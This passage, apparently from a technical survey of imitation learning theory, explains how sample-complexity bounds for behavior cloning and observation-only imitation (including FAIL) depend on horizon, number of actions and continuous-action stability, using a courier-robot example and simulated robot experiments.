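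Now suppose he chooses separately at each junction, with the same probability each time, and each choice affects only one point. Every demonstration then contains 100 choices, and the robot can combine them because it fits a single probability to all the junctions. Its reward is off by about 4/√n points, so 16 demonstrations are enough to bring the error down to about one point. σ² is about 2,500 in the first version and 25 in the second, and the number of demonstrations needed also falls by a factor of 100.

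With dense rewards, σ² can be of order H² if early choices determine everything that follows. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes the resulting bounds as H log |Π|/n for deterministic experts and H√(log |Π|/n) for stochastic ones. Under the second bound, holding the gap to a fixed number of points requires a number of demonstrations proportional to H². Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, even for stationary policies. But if no single choice changes the expected reward by more than μ in either direction, σ² is at most μ²H and the requirement grows only linearly with H.

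They also prove that the dependence on σ² is tight and that interaction doesn't remove it without further assumptions about the policy class. In the lobby example, asking the porter which route he would take only gives the learner one more random sample from the same distribution.

All of this assumes that the learner should copy the expert's randomness. If the randomness is unwanted noise and the learner has to recover the policy behind it, Sriraman and colleagues' upper bound for learning from demonstrations can grow exponentially with H.

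### Experiments with longer and longer episodes

To test the predicted independence from H, Foster and colleagues chose tasks that they could stop after any number of steps. In Walker2d, the learner uses continuous actions to control the joints of a simulated two-legged robot as it walks. BeamRider is an Atari game with a small set of discrete actions. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its trajectories and trained a learner on them with log loss. They repeated this for different horizons and numbers of demonstrations, and scaled the rewards so that longer episodes did not offer more total reward.

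The Walker2d experiments used horizons from 50 to 500 steps and up to several hundred demonstrations. The gap between expert and learner shrank with more demonstrations but did not depend on the horizon. In BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 300, learners did slightly better on longer episodes. One plausible reason is that a longer demonstration gives a shared network more decisions to learn from, whereas the theorem counts each demonstration as a single observation.

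A simplified text-generation experiment used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each generated symbol was one decision, so a longer text meant a longer horizon. The imitator's performance was again largely independent of H, though the paper describes these results as more nuanced than those for the two control tasks.

The design uses a fixed reward range and networks that share their parameters across steps, the conditions under which the theory predicts no effect of H. It does not test separate networks for each step, for which the bound is H times as large. Flat curves on a few tasks also cannot confirm the bound in general, since it covers the worst environment for a given policy class. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the policy with the lowest log loss, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

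Walker2d is a special case because its actions are continuous. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* notes that log loss cannot be relied on to imitate a deterministic expert with continuous actions when the transitions are also deterministic. The learner's action can be extremely close to the expert's without ever equaling it, so the probability of an exact match is not useful. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs tasks of this kind in which small errors grow exponentially with H. The growth persists even if the cost is scaled so that it doesn't add up over the steps, or if the learner is given demonstrations of any length. The flat curves for Walker2d therefore show that errors do not grow this way on this task, with this expert and up to 500 steps.

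## How the number of actions enters the bounds

Adding corridors to every junction makes the courier's task harder, but how much harder depends on the learner. Suppose the trip has 20 steps and the number of actions A rises from 10 to 20. A learner that searches for a single rewarded path then has 20²⁰ paths to try instead of 10²⁰, about a million times as many. A learner that copies recorded actions in a building with few junctions may need no extra demonstrations. The difference comes from how much each learner finds out about the actions it did not take.

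Research on online learning isolates this effect. *Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Graph-Structured Feedback* (2014) considers a player who picks one of A options in each of T rounds. Ignoring logarithms, the regret grows as √T if the player sees every option's loss after each round, and as √(AT) if the player sees only the chosen option's loss. If the player also sees the losses of some other options, the regret grows as √(BT), where B is between 1 and A. For example, if the options are 20 corridors on four floors, and trying one shows the loss for every corridor on its floor, B is 4. Dividing regret by T gives the average per round, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given average doesn't depend on A when the player sees every loss, is proportional to B when the player sees some of the others, and is proportional to A when the player sees only the chosen option's loss.

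### Action labels

For the purposes of imitation, the expert's action in a state rules out all the others, so the learner doesn't need to try them. The general bound for behavior cloning therefore depends on the number of actions, A, only through log |Π|, where Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from. With S states and deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, there are A^S policies, so log |Π| is S ln A. For 1,000 states, going from ten actions to twenty raises log |Π| from 2,303 to 2,996, an increase of 30 percent. The percentage is the same if policies can use a different rule at each step. If Π is instead a fixed set of a million policies, adding actions that none of them uses doesn't change the bound.

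Even the 30 percent disappears when the learner copies the recorded action in each state separately. For N demonstrations, this method's bound of order SH²/N does not contain A, because the probability of reaching a state missing from the demonstrations doesn't depend on how many actions are available there. A random guess in a missing state is wrong 90 percent of the time with ten actions and 95 percent with twenty, but the bound holds even if every such guess is wrong.

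If the expert is stochastic, the bound seems to depend on the number of actions, A, again, because the learner has to estimate a probability for every action. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the error of such an estimate typically falls only as √(A/N). Inserting this error into the classical analysis would give a bound that depends on A.

They avoid this by comparing trajectories instead of probabilities. A learner that copies the recorded frequencies in effect picks one past visit to its current state at random and repeats what the expert did then. Averaged over all the demonstrations the learner might have received, that action has exactly the expert's distribution. The learner's expected reward can therefore differ from the expert's only on trajectories that reach a state with no recorded visits. In any single dataset the frequencies may be far from the expert's probabilities,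 but the bound is on the expected gap, in which datasets that raise the learner's reward offset those that lower it.

### Values for every action

Suppose that in every state it visits, the learner receives a noisy but on average correct estimate of the expert's cost-to-go for each of the A actions. Sun and colleagues weight single actions the same way they weighted paths on the tree, with separate weights for every state and step. After each episode, the learner multiplies each action's probability by e^(−η × estimated cost), where η sets the speed of learning, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

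For one state with n visits and costs between 0 and Q, a standard result bounds the regret by

ln(A)/η + (η/2) × (sum over visits of the average squared cost),

where the average uses the learner's current probabilities. The first term reflects the starting point, at which the best action has a probability of only 1/A. Repeated multiplication can raise this probability exponentially fast, so the cost is ln A, not A. The second term is at most ηnQ²/2, because an average of squared costs can't exceed the largest of them. Choosing η to minimize the sum gives Q√(2n ln A).

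At any given step, the N episodes make N visits, divided among S states. The total regret is largest when every state gets N/S of them, which gives Q√(2S ln(A) N). Adding up the H steps and applying the performance difference lemma yields

total regret ≤ HQ√(2S ln(A) N).

This has the same order as Sun and colleagues' bound, where Q is the expert's largest cost-to-go. Ignoring constants, with 50 junctions, 20 steps and Q = 1, the average regret per episode falls to 0.1 after about 4.6 million episodes with ten corridors and 6 million with twenty.

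The factor ln A is unavoidable when the estimates are noisy, because a poor action is more likely to look good by chance when there are more actions. With exact values, the factor would disappear, since one visit to a state would identify its best action regardless of how many there were. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(S ln(A) N) for tasks with a single decision, in which each episode starts in one of S states at random. Because H is 1 in this proof, it confirms the dependence on S, A and N but not on the horizon.

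Sun and colleagues compare their bound with that of a reward-only algorithm from 2010, whose regret is of order HS√(HAN). The 2010 bound is larger by a factor of roughly √(HAS), which is 100 for the hospital with ten corridors and 141 with twenty. Both are upper bounds, and later reward-only algorithms have better ones. But the best possible reward-only bound for a task with few states still contains √A, so twice as many actions require twice as many episodes.

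### One value per visit

A learner often can't observe the cost-to-go of all A actions, because it has to take an action to find out what follows. Suppose that at each visit it picks one action uniformly at random and observes only that action's cost-to-go. Importance weighting turns this observation into an estimate for every action by assigning A times the observed cost to the action tried and 0 to the others.

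At junction 7, the three corridors lead to a delivery with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0, so their probabilities of failure are 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Trying the middle corridor produces the estimates 0, 1.2 and 0. All three are wrong, but averaging the estimates from the three possible trials gives the correct value for each corridor.

The estimates are also much noisier. The middle corridor's squared estimate is 1.44 in one trial out of three and 0 in the other two, so it averages 0.48, three times the true squared cost of 0.16. With A actions, the average squared estimate is A times the true squared cost. The second term in the regret bound above therefore becomes ηnAQ²/2, and the final result becomes HQ√(2SA ln(A) N). The learner now needs A times as many episodes, about 46 million for ten corridors and 120 million for twenty.

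Ross and Bagnell mention importance weighting as an option but prove their guarantee for regression. They train a model to predict the cost-to-go of each action, and the learner takes the action with the lowest prediction. Their bound on the performance gap is proportional to the square root of the product of A, the number of actions, and the average squared prediction error. The factor of A appears because trying actions uniformly keeps only the average error small. The learner can still choose a bad action if the model badly underestimates its cost, and the squared error on that one action can be as large as A times the average.

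To keep this bound fixed when A doubles, the prediction error has to halve. If the error is inversely proportional to the amount of data, halving it takes twice as much data. However, the theorem also includes a sampling error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving that error takes four times as many examples. Ross and Bagnell note that other ways of training the policy avoid the outer square root in their bound, so the quadratic growth comes from this particular proof. They also describe testing actions uniformly as inefficient and suggest choosing them more selectively.

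### The environment cost of complete values

The factor A remains even if the learner obtains every value by running the expert, because it has to return to each state A times, try a different action each time and let the expert finish the episode. A run from step h takes H − h + 1 moves, so for H = 20 the runs for each action total 210 moves over the whole episode. The estimates for one episode therefore take 2,100 moves with ten corridors and 4,200 with twenty.

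Testing one action per state takes only 210 moves per episode, but the learner needs ten or twenty times as many episodes, so the expert makes the same total number of moves as when testing every action. Testing every action reduces the number of episodes in the regret bound by a factor of A but increases environment use within each episode by the same factor.

Both calculations assume that the learner can return to a state after the expert has finished. Without a simulator, each trip yields only one cost-to-go value, and Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that this can make cost-to-go methods impractical. DAgger needs only action labels and gets 20 of them from the same trip. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then using cost-to-go values to refine the result. In tasks such as parsing, a program can often calculate these values quickly from the correct answer, so a larger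 A requires more computation but no more interaction with the environment.

The table shows how the data needed for a fixed performance gap, or a fixed average regret, grows with A. The last column gives the effect of going from 10 to 20 actions at H = 20.

| Feedback | What the count measures | Growth with A | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, one rewarded path | Episodes | A^H | 1,048,576 times |
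| Reward only, few states | Episodes | A | 2 times |
| Action labels, general bound for all deterministic policies | Demonstrations | ln A | 1.3 times |
| Action labels, copied state by state | Demonstrations | None | None |
| Noisy values for every action | Episodes | ln A | 1.3 times |
| Noisy value for one random action per visit | Episodes | A ln A | 2.6 times |
| Noisy values for every action, from expert runs | Moves in the environment | A ln A | 2.6 times |

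When demonstrations don't show the expert's actions, the bound also again includes a linear factor of A, the number of actions, because the learner must try actions to find out what they do.

### When the actions are continuous

A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range, so A is infinite and most rows of the table become useless. The bounds for action labels also fail, because they rely on the learner matching the expert's action exactly.

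In an example from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, the learner can predict the expert's action to within about 1/n after n demonstrations, but its disagreement rate stays at 1 however large n is.

The size of an error is a more useful measure here, and the key question is whether small errors stay small. A system is stable if the effect of any small disturbance decays at least exponentially over time, up to a constant factor. It is open-loop stable if this holds when it follows a fixed sequence of actions, and closed-loop stable if this holds when a policy chooses each action based on the current state.

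Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that small errors can grow exponentially even when the system is stable in both senses, with the expert's policy closing the loop. They compare the learner's training error ε, measured on the expert's states, with its execution error, the extra cost when it acts by itself. In their family of tasks, some learner can achieve a training error of order ε, but the execution error in the worst case is at least of order

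min{1.05^H × ε, a cap that depends on how smooth the learner's policy is}.

The factor 1.05^H is about 2.7 at H = 20, 130 at H = 100, and 17,000 at H = 200. In one version with a four-dimensional state, ε falls as 1/n, so at error levels below the cap, each additional 100 steps multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 130.

The result holds when the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't interact with it to find out. The learner's policy must also depend only on the current state and change smoothly with it, and any randomness in its actions must have the same distribution in every state. The bound covers every training method that meets these conditions, including behavior cloning, offline inverse reinforcement learning, and methods that are also given the cost function.

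The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations. The expert's states in both vary forward and back but never drift sideways, so the demonstrations do not show how to correct a drift. A smooth policy responds to a small drift roughly in proportion, with some slope a. For one choice of constants, a learner that copies the expert's forward-and-back behavior multiplies the drift at each step by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. The expert knows which system it is in, so it removes the drift in one step by choosing a = −1.5 in the first and a = 0.875 in the second.

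The learner has to choose one slope for both systems. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which multiplies the drift by 1.1875 per step in one system and by −1.1875 in the other, so its size grows about 31-fold over 20 steps in both. If the learner did nothing, the drift would die out. But in the first system this stability depends on an interaction between the two directions, and copying the expert cancels that interaction. The drift starts in another region of the task, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can't reproduce exactly.

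In simulations of this construction, the learned policy performed worse when run as training continued, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies.

If the system is unstable without the expert's corrections, the same work proves a lower bound of order 2^H × ε, up to a constant cap. The bound applies to any learner that has only the demonstrations, even one that uses the full history or chooses its actions at random. At H = 20, the factor 2^H is about a million. For a trip of that length, the proof needs a state with at least 30 dimensions, and this minimum grows with the logarithm of H.

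Knowing the dynamics would prevent the exponential growth, because the learner could consider only policies that keep the system stable. A wide enough range of expert states also helps. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the execution error of ordinary behavior cloning grows only polynomially with H if the expert stabilizes the system and the expert's states have a smooth, sufficiently spread-out distribution at each step after the first.

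### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Robotics researchers often train policies to predict several actions at once. The robot carries out the whole sequence, or chunk, before observing the state again and predicting the next one. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent exponential growth in error in open-loop stable systems. With long enough chunks, the learner's trajectory error is at most its training error times a constant that does not depend on H.

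During a chunk, the robot doesn't respond to drift, so it can't respond wrongly, and the system's own stability reduces the drift. Suppose each new look at the state could make the drift ten times as large, while each step without looking shrinks it by 20 percent. After ten such steps, the drift would still be slightly larger than before the look, but after eleven it would be smaller. If a look could make the drift a hundred times as large, chunks of 21 steps would be enough. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants.

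The guarantee requires the robot to carry out the whole chunk before replanning, because a policy that predicts ten actions but replans after the first still responds to the drift at every step. It also requires the learner to plan with a policy that is stable in the learner's model of the system, although this model can be inaccurate.

Researchers had often attributed the success of chunking to information missing from the robot's observations. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated tool-hanging task in which the robot observed the full state. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks still raised the success rate sharply. Open-loop stability is a reasonable assumption for many robot arms, because the policy only chooses a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm toward it.

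When the system itself is unstable, chunking doesn't help, and the lower bound of 2^H rules out any remedy that keeps the same demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore change how the expert collects the demonstrations. In some episodes, they add random noise to the expert's actions as the system carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The noise pushes the system off course, and the demonstrations then show how the expert corrects it.

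The noise spreads the states most in the directions where the system amplifies disturbances, which are also the directions in which the learner's errors would grow, so it doesn't have to cover every direction. Zhang and colleagues prove that the noise prevents errors from compounding exponentially if the expert stabilizes the system and both the policy and the dynamics are smooth. They collect all the data before training, so the expert doesn't have to label the learner's own states, as it does in DAgger. On a simulated running robot, enough noise made behavior cloning perform about as well as methods that collect data in rounds.

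Some episodes have to remain free of noise because, in a nonlinear system, the average path of noisy episodes can differ from that of clean ones. A learner trained only on noisy episodes may therefore never see the path it is supposed to follow. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this leaves an error proportional to the fourth power of the noise level, and additional noisy demonstrations are very unlikely to remove it.

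### Dividing actions into bins

Another approach is to quantize the actions, replacing each continuous action with the nearest value in a finite set, for example by dividing the range of every joint into equal bins. The number of actions is then finite again, and the learner can use log loss.

For a robot arm with seven joints and 100 bins per joint, the number of actions A is 10¹⁴. Halving the width of the bins multiplies A by 128, but ln A rises only from 32 to 37. A method whose data requirement grows with A would be impractical here, but one whose bound depends on log |Π| could still be practical.

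*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* bounds the combined effect of limited data and rounding. Let ε now be the largest error from rounding an action to its bin. For a deterministic expert in a suitably stable system, the performance gap is of order

H log |Π|/n + Hε,

when a small rounding error changes the state by a proportionally small amount and the expert's action changes slowly enough from one state to the next. Narrower bins reduce the second term but increase the first, because there are more policies to choose from.

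The analysis takes the quantizer as fixed, but a simple case shows the tradeoff in choosing one. Suppose the action is a number between 0 and 1, the learner divides this range into b equal bins, and a policy assigns one bin to each of 50 kinds of situation. Then log |Π| is 50 ln b and ε is 1/(2b). With 20 steps and 5,000 demonstrations, the bound is 1.46 points for 10 bins, 0.98 for 50 and 1.26 for 500, ignoring constants. The bound is smallest with n/100 bins, where n is the number of demonstrations, so doubling n halves the best bin width. With 10 bins, the bound never falls below one point, however large n is.

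Cao and Xie also prove lower bounds for methods that learn the policy for each step without using data from later steps. The bounds are of order H(1/n + ε) for deterministic experts and H(1/√n + ε) for stochastic ones, so with these methods rounding adds an error that more data can't remove. Their upper bound for stochastic experts is H√(log |Π|/n) + H²ε, in which the rounding term grows with the square of the horizon.

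These bounds don't contradict the exponential lower bound for smooth policies, because a binned policy can jump from one value to another. The upper bounds require a different kind of smoothness, in which a stochastic policy chooses each bin with nearly the same probability in nearby states, and a deterministic policy chooses bins that are close together. A learner that drifts slightly from the expert's path then still acts much as it would have on the path, and the system's stability limits the effect of the drift. Quantization doesn't provide this stability, so it doesn't solve the problem of unstable systems.

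The choice of quantizer also matters. Rounding to equal bins changes every action by at most ε, but some robotics systems learn their set of values from the expert's data, which keeps the rounding error small only on average. Cao and Xie construct a stable task where such a quantizer has a tiny average error on the expert's trajectories. The resulting policy still loses a constant amount of reward per step, even with unlimited data, because a slight drift takes it to states where the quantizer rounds the expert's actions badly.

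They also propose a method that doesn't require smooth policies. The learner trains a model of the transitions alongside the policy, simulates the whole trip from its actual starting state, and then carries out the simulated actions without looking at the real states. This works like a single chunk lasting the entire episode and reduces the rounding term for stochastic experts from H²ε to Hε. With 20 steps and ε = 0.001, the term falls from 0.4 points to 0.02. However, the learner needs enough demonstrations to learn the transitions as well as the policy, and its model class must contain the true transitions.

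## Learning from demonstrations that show no actions

Behavior cloning needs demonstrations that include the expert's actions, but many recordings leave them out. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano give the example of a driving video, which shows how the car moves but not what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) link the recent interest in learning from states alone to how hard it can be to obtain expert actions. In this setting, the courier robot has only film of the porter's trips and its own practice, and it receives no rewards.

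### Following a filmed path through the tree

Sun and colleagues used a binary search tree to measure how much learning suffers when demonstrations omit actions. Each leaf gives a random reward, and the best leaf's average reward is ε higher than the others'. A learner with only the reward faces a bandit problem with one slot machine per leaf. By a known lower bound, for any strategy that makes fewer than K/(72ε²) plays on K machines, there are cases where it picks a wrong machine with probability at least 1/3. For a tree with H = 20 decisions and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 million episodes, and it grows as 2^H/ε².

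Suppose the learner has a film of one trip by an optimal expert, showing the states but not the actions. In the first episode, the learner goes left at the root, notes the state it reaches, and finishes the episode with any actions. In the next episode, it goes right at the root. One of the two states it reached matches the second state in the film, so the learner keeps the action that led there and tests both actions at the next junction in the same way. It learns the expert's whole sequence of actions in at most two episodes per decision, or 40 in all. With three corridors per junction, it needs at most 60 episodes.

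Even when demonstrations show no actions, imitation learning needs exponentially fewer trials than reinforcement learning, because the learner can check each action by comparing the next state with the one in the demonstration. It can therefore work out the actions one at a time, so the numbers of trials needed for each step add up instead of multiplying.

This works because each action on the tree leads to one fixed state, and no two actions lead to the same state. Suppose instead that the left corridor leads the robot to the lift with probability 0.9 and to the stairs otherwise, while the middle corridor leads to the lift with probability 0.3. The porter always takes the middle corridor, but seeing him at the lift on one trip doesn't show which corridor he took.

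An inverse model can fill in the missing actions by estimating each one from two successive states. But as Sun and colleagues point out, the right estimate depends on how often the person in the film chooses each action, which the learner doesn't know and can't find out through more practice. If the robot trains the model on its own random practice, the model assigns the left corridor a probability of 0.75 after an arrival at the lift and 0.125 after an arrival at the stairs. A robot that learns from these estimates goes left on 31 percent of its trips and reaches the lift on 49 percent, while the porter reaches it on 30 percent.

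The answer is in the film, but finding it requires looking at all the porter's trips together. A robot that reaches the lift on 30 percent of its trips must be taking the middle corridor every time.

### Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning

Sun and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm, Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning, or FAIL. It learns a separate policy for each step, starting with the first. For step h, it works as follows:

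1. Start an episode and follow the policies already learned for steps 1 to h − 1.
2. Take one of the A actions uniformly at random, and record the state, the action and the next state. Repeat this in n episodes.
3. Collect the states that the expert's demonstrations show at step h + 1.
4. Choose the policy for step h whose next states are hardest to tell apart from the expert's.
5. Fix this policy and move on to the next step.

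In step 4, the learner uses importance weighting to predict where each candidate policy would lead. It weights each recorded next state by A · π(a | x), where π(a | x) is the probability that the candidate would have taken the recorded action. Suppose that in 1,000 random trials at the junction above, 450 of the 500 left turns and 150 of the 500 trips down the middle ended at the lift. To evaluate "always left", the learner gives left turns a weight of 2 and middle trips a weight of 0, so its estimated probability of reaching the lift is 2 × 450/1,000 = 0.9. The estimate for "always middle" is 0.3, the same as the porter's probability.

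To compare whole distributions of states, FAIL uses a class F of discriminators. A discriminator f is a function that assigns a number to every state, such as 1 for the lift and 0 for anywhere else. The mismatch of a policy is the largest difference that any discriminator in F finds:

max over f in F of [ (1/n) Σ A π(aᵢ | xᵢ) f(x′ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) ],

where x′ᵢ are the learner's recorded next states and x̃ᵢ are the expert's. The learner looks for the policy with the smallest mismatch by repeating two moves. It finds the discriminator that best separates the current policy from the expert, and then adjusts the policy to do well against all the discriminators found so far. These rounds take computation but no new data.

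A small mismatch means a small loss of reward under two assumptions. The reward must depend only on states, and F must contain the expert's value function V for each step, where V(x) is the expected total reward from state x if the expert acts from then on. If the learner's next states have the same average V as the expert's, the learner has lost no expected reward so far, even if the states differ in other ways.

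### Choosing the discriminators

Sun and colleagues prove that if F contains every possible function, learning is impossible when there are many states. In their example, the learner makes a single decision between two actions. The first leads to a random state in one half of the state space, and the second to a random state in the other half. Suppose each half contains a million states, and the learner collects 100 samples from each action and 100 from the expert. With probability about 0.99, none of the expert's samples matches any of the learner's samples from the action the expert took. An unrestricted discriminator can then assign 1 to all the learner's samples and −1 to all the expert's, whichever action the learner took, so both actions look equally wrong. Film of a hospital has the same problem, since no two frames are identical. In the two-action example, a discriminator that depends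 only on which half a state is in would separate the actions immediately.

If F is too limited, the right action can look wrong to the learner. Suppose the porter switches on a corridor light at step 5 and the robot doesn't. The light has no effect on deliveries. At step 7, no discriminator in F depends on the switch, so the robot's states look the same as the porter's. At step 8, a discriminator does depend on whether the corridor is lit. Even if the robot copies the porter's action exactly, its next state now looks wrong, and a worse corridor that happens to be lit may look better.

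The inherent Bellman error measures how badly this can go wrong. For a discriminator g at step h + 1, let (Γg)(x) be the average value of g at the next state if the expert acts in state x. The error is

max over h, max over g in F at step h + 1, min over f in F at step h, of the largest |f(x) − (Γg)(x)| over all states x.

The error is zero if every discriminator, traced back one step, gives another discriminator in the class. In the example, g depends on the light, so Γg depends on the switch, and no discriminator at step 7 comes close to it. Adding one that depends on the switch would fix this step, but then the class at step 6 would have to account for the switch too. Enlarging the class therefore does not always reduce the error.

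FAIL's guarantee uses a milder version, which averages |f(x) − (Γg)(x)| over the states that the learner and the expert visit instead of taking its value at the worst state. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) also relaxes the definition, for reinforcement learning on data that another policy collected. It takes the maximum only over functions g that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation.

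### Where H⁵A comes from

Let total reward be at most 1, and let the policy and discriminator classes contain the expert's policy and value function at every step. With n = A log(|Π||F|H/δ)/ε² episodes per step and as many demonstrations, ignoring constants, Theorem 3.3 bounds the performance gap by an expression of order

H² · (average inherent Bellman error) + H²ε.

The number of demonstrations and episodes has no effect on the first term. If the Bellman error is 0.001 and H is 20, this term can be as large as 0.4, or 40 percent of the maximum reward. To bring the second term down to α, the learner needs ε = α/H². It collects n episodes for each of H steps, so the total is of order

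H⁵ A log(|Π||F|) / α².

Doubling the number of actions doubles this, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 32.

The factor A comes from importance weighting, which multiplies the variance of the estimates by up to about A. The total contains A instead of A^H because the robot has already learned how to reach the step where it acts at random, and there is only one such step per episode. The logarithm is now of the number of pairs of a policy and a discriminator.

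One factor of H comes from collecting a new batch of episodes for every step, and the other four come from the way errors add up. Even if the learner used the expert's own policy at step h, it would inherit the mismatch from the step before, plus at most twice the Bellman error. Imperfect training adds about ε. The mismatch after h steps can therefore be of order hε, and summing over all H steps gives a total of order H²ε. Since the data requirement grows with 1/ε², the factor H² in the error becomes H⁴ in the amount of data.

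If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, one of these sums is unnecessary. The reward function at the last step is the expert's value function there, so it is already one of the discriminators. The final mismatch therefore bounds the performance gap directly. That mismatch is of order Hε, which reduces the sample requirement from H⁵ to H³. The H⁵ bound also covers rewards at every step.

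With 20 steps, three actions, a million policies and a million discriminators per step, and α = δ = 0.05, the published bound is about 120 billion episodes and 6 billion demonstrations, ignoring constants. The theorem sets the two numbers equal at each step only for simplicity. The expert's states need no reweighting, so a separate calculation would remove the factor A from the number of demonstrations. For policies of the same size, the reward-only method that acts at random throughout and reweights whole trajectories needs about 390 trillion episodes. Doubling the steps to 40 multiplies that number by roughly 7 billion.

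### Removing the Bellman error

The Bellman error disappears if the learner knows how to group observations correctly, for example by sorting film frames by junction. All observations in a group must have the same reward, the same expert behavior and the same probabilities of leading to each group. The discriminators then assign one number to each group. The error also disappears if rewards, transitions and the expert's policy change smoothly from state to state, and F contains all sufficiently smooth functions. But the amount of data needed then grows as 1/ε^(2+d), where d is a measure of the dimension of the state space. With d = 3, halving ε takes 32 times as much data.

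Having an expert present during training removes the error without such assumptions. In the interactive version of FAIL, the robot follows its own policy to a junction, and the porter takes over for one step. The robot sees only where he ends up. It compares his next states with those it reaches itself from the same distribution of states, so mismatches from earlier steps don't carry over. In the corridor light example, the robot and the porter both start with the light off.

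Sun and colleagues prove a gap of at most Hε for this version, so it needs on the order of H³A log(|Π||F|)/α² episodes. In the 20-step example, that is about 290 million episodes, 400 times fewer than before, but the porter has to take over in a similar number of them. When the only reward comes at the end, the shorter argument above already gives H³ without interaction, so the main benefit of having the porter there is removing the Bellman error.

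With action labels, by contrast, interaction does not improve the worst-case rates that Rajaraman et al. and Foster et al. proved for deterministic experts. Foster et al. show that this holds, up to a logarithmic factor, even under a more lenient way of counting borrowed from active learning.

Sun and colleagues left open whether realizability alone is enough for a learner without interaction, but they showed that it is if the learner starts with a class of models that contains the true transition rule. The learner can use these models to build all the discriminators it needs, which makes the Bellman error zero, and the data requirement stays polynomial in H, A and the logarithms of the class sizes. However, a direct implementation would take time that grows as |F|^H. A later paper, *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization* (2020), studies learning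 a shared representation from several experts. It still requires the discriminators to be nearly closed under the operation Γ, and it also assumes that the learner can reset the environment to any state.

### Tests on simulated robots

Sun and colleagues compared FAIL with GAIL, an established adversarial method, on three simulated tasks. In Swimmer, a chain of links must move forward through a fluid. In Reacher and FetchReach, a robot arm must reach a target. GAIL normally compares both states and actions, so they removed the actions from its input. This version of GAIL used reinforcement learning to match the expert's states averaged over the whole episode. FAIL chose among five values for each dimension of the action. Each method had 6, 12 or 25 demonstrations and one million training samples, and each result is an average over ten runs.

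| Task | Steps | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | At every step | GAIL better in some configurations |
| Reacher | 50 | At every step | FAIL better in every configuration |
| Reacher | 50 | For reaching the target | FAIL clearly better |
| FetchReach | 50 | For reaching the target | FAIL clearly better |

Sun and colleagues attribute the sparse-reward results to the order of events. Success in these tasks depends on where the arm is at the end, and FAIL matches the expert's states separately at every step, including the last. An average over the episode does not show whether the arm reached the target early or late.

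"Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone" attributes FAIL's weaker result on Swimmer to the task's longer horizon. FAIL learns 100 policies there, each from its own share of the data, while GAIL trains a single policy on all of it. The result agrees with the bound, but it is weak evidence for the effect of the horizon, because Swimmer also differs from the other tasks in its mechanics. When training samples were scarce, at around 250,000, a variant that keeps updating the earlier policies with data FAIL discards did better.

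### What no algorithm can avoid

FAIL gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed, and Moulin, Neu and Viano prove a lower bound. In their setting, an episode ends with a fixed probability after each step and lasts H steps on average, and each step earns a reward of at most one. To compare their results with FAIL's, let α be the performance gap as a fraction of the maximum total reward.

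The first proof uses an environment with two states, the ward and the basement. The robot earns points in the ward, and one of its A commands, which the expert always uses, gives it a slightly better chance of staying there. Even if the learner knows the exact time the expert spends in the ward, it can't identify the command from the film, because renumbering the commands would leave the film unchanged. Purely offline learning is therefore impossible, though a single labeled action would reveal the command.

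To find the command by practice, the learner has to try all A commands often enough to detect a small difference in probability. Moulin and colleagues show that this takes on the order of A/α² episodes. Ignoring constants, that is about 4,000 episodes for ten commands and α = 0.05, and 8,000 for twenty. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* notes that earlier lower bounds for imitation applied only to the expert's data, not to the learner's own practice.

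In the second proof, the learner knows the transitions completely but not which of the two states earns the points. The expert spends slightly more than half of its time in the ward in one version of the task and exactly half in the other. Distinguishing 51 percent from 50 takes on the order of 10,000 filmed states, as it would with flips of a biased coin. If the film also showed the expert's actions, seeing one action in the ward would be enough.

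In general, the learner needs on the order of 1/α² expert states when rewards are at most one point per step, even if the expert is deterministic. With action labels and a deterministic expert, the number of samples needed grows only as 1/α.

Moulin and colleagues propose an algorithm that reaches this limit for expert data, up to logarithmic factors. It is a form of adversarial imitation for environments in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. It needs on the order of d³H^(5/2) log A/α² episodes of practice, so doubling the horizon multiplies that number by about 5.7 instead of 32. It also learns a single policy for all steps.

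In the two-state example, d is 2 + 2A, so the lower bound on practice is proportional to d as well as to A. The linear factor A in FAIL's bound is therefore unavoidable in general, though a learner can do better when many actions share a few features.

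## Reinforcement learning that starts from the expert's states

FAIL used the expert's states to check where the learner's actions led, and it needed no reward. A learner that receives the reward can instead start its own episodes from the expert's states. It then needs neither the expert's actions nor a way to compare its states with the expert's.

### Working backwards through the tree

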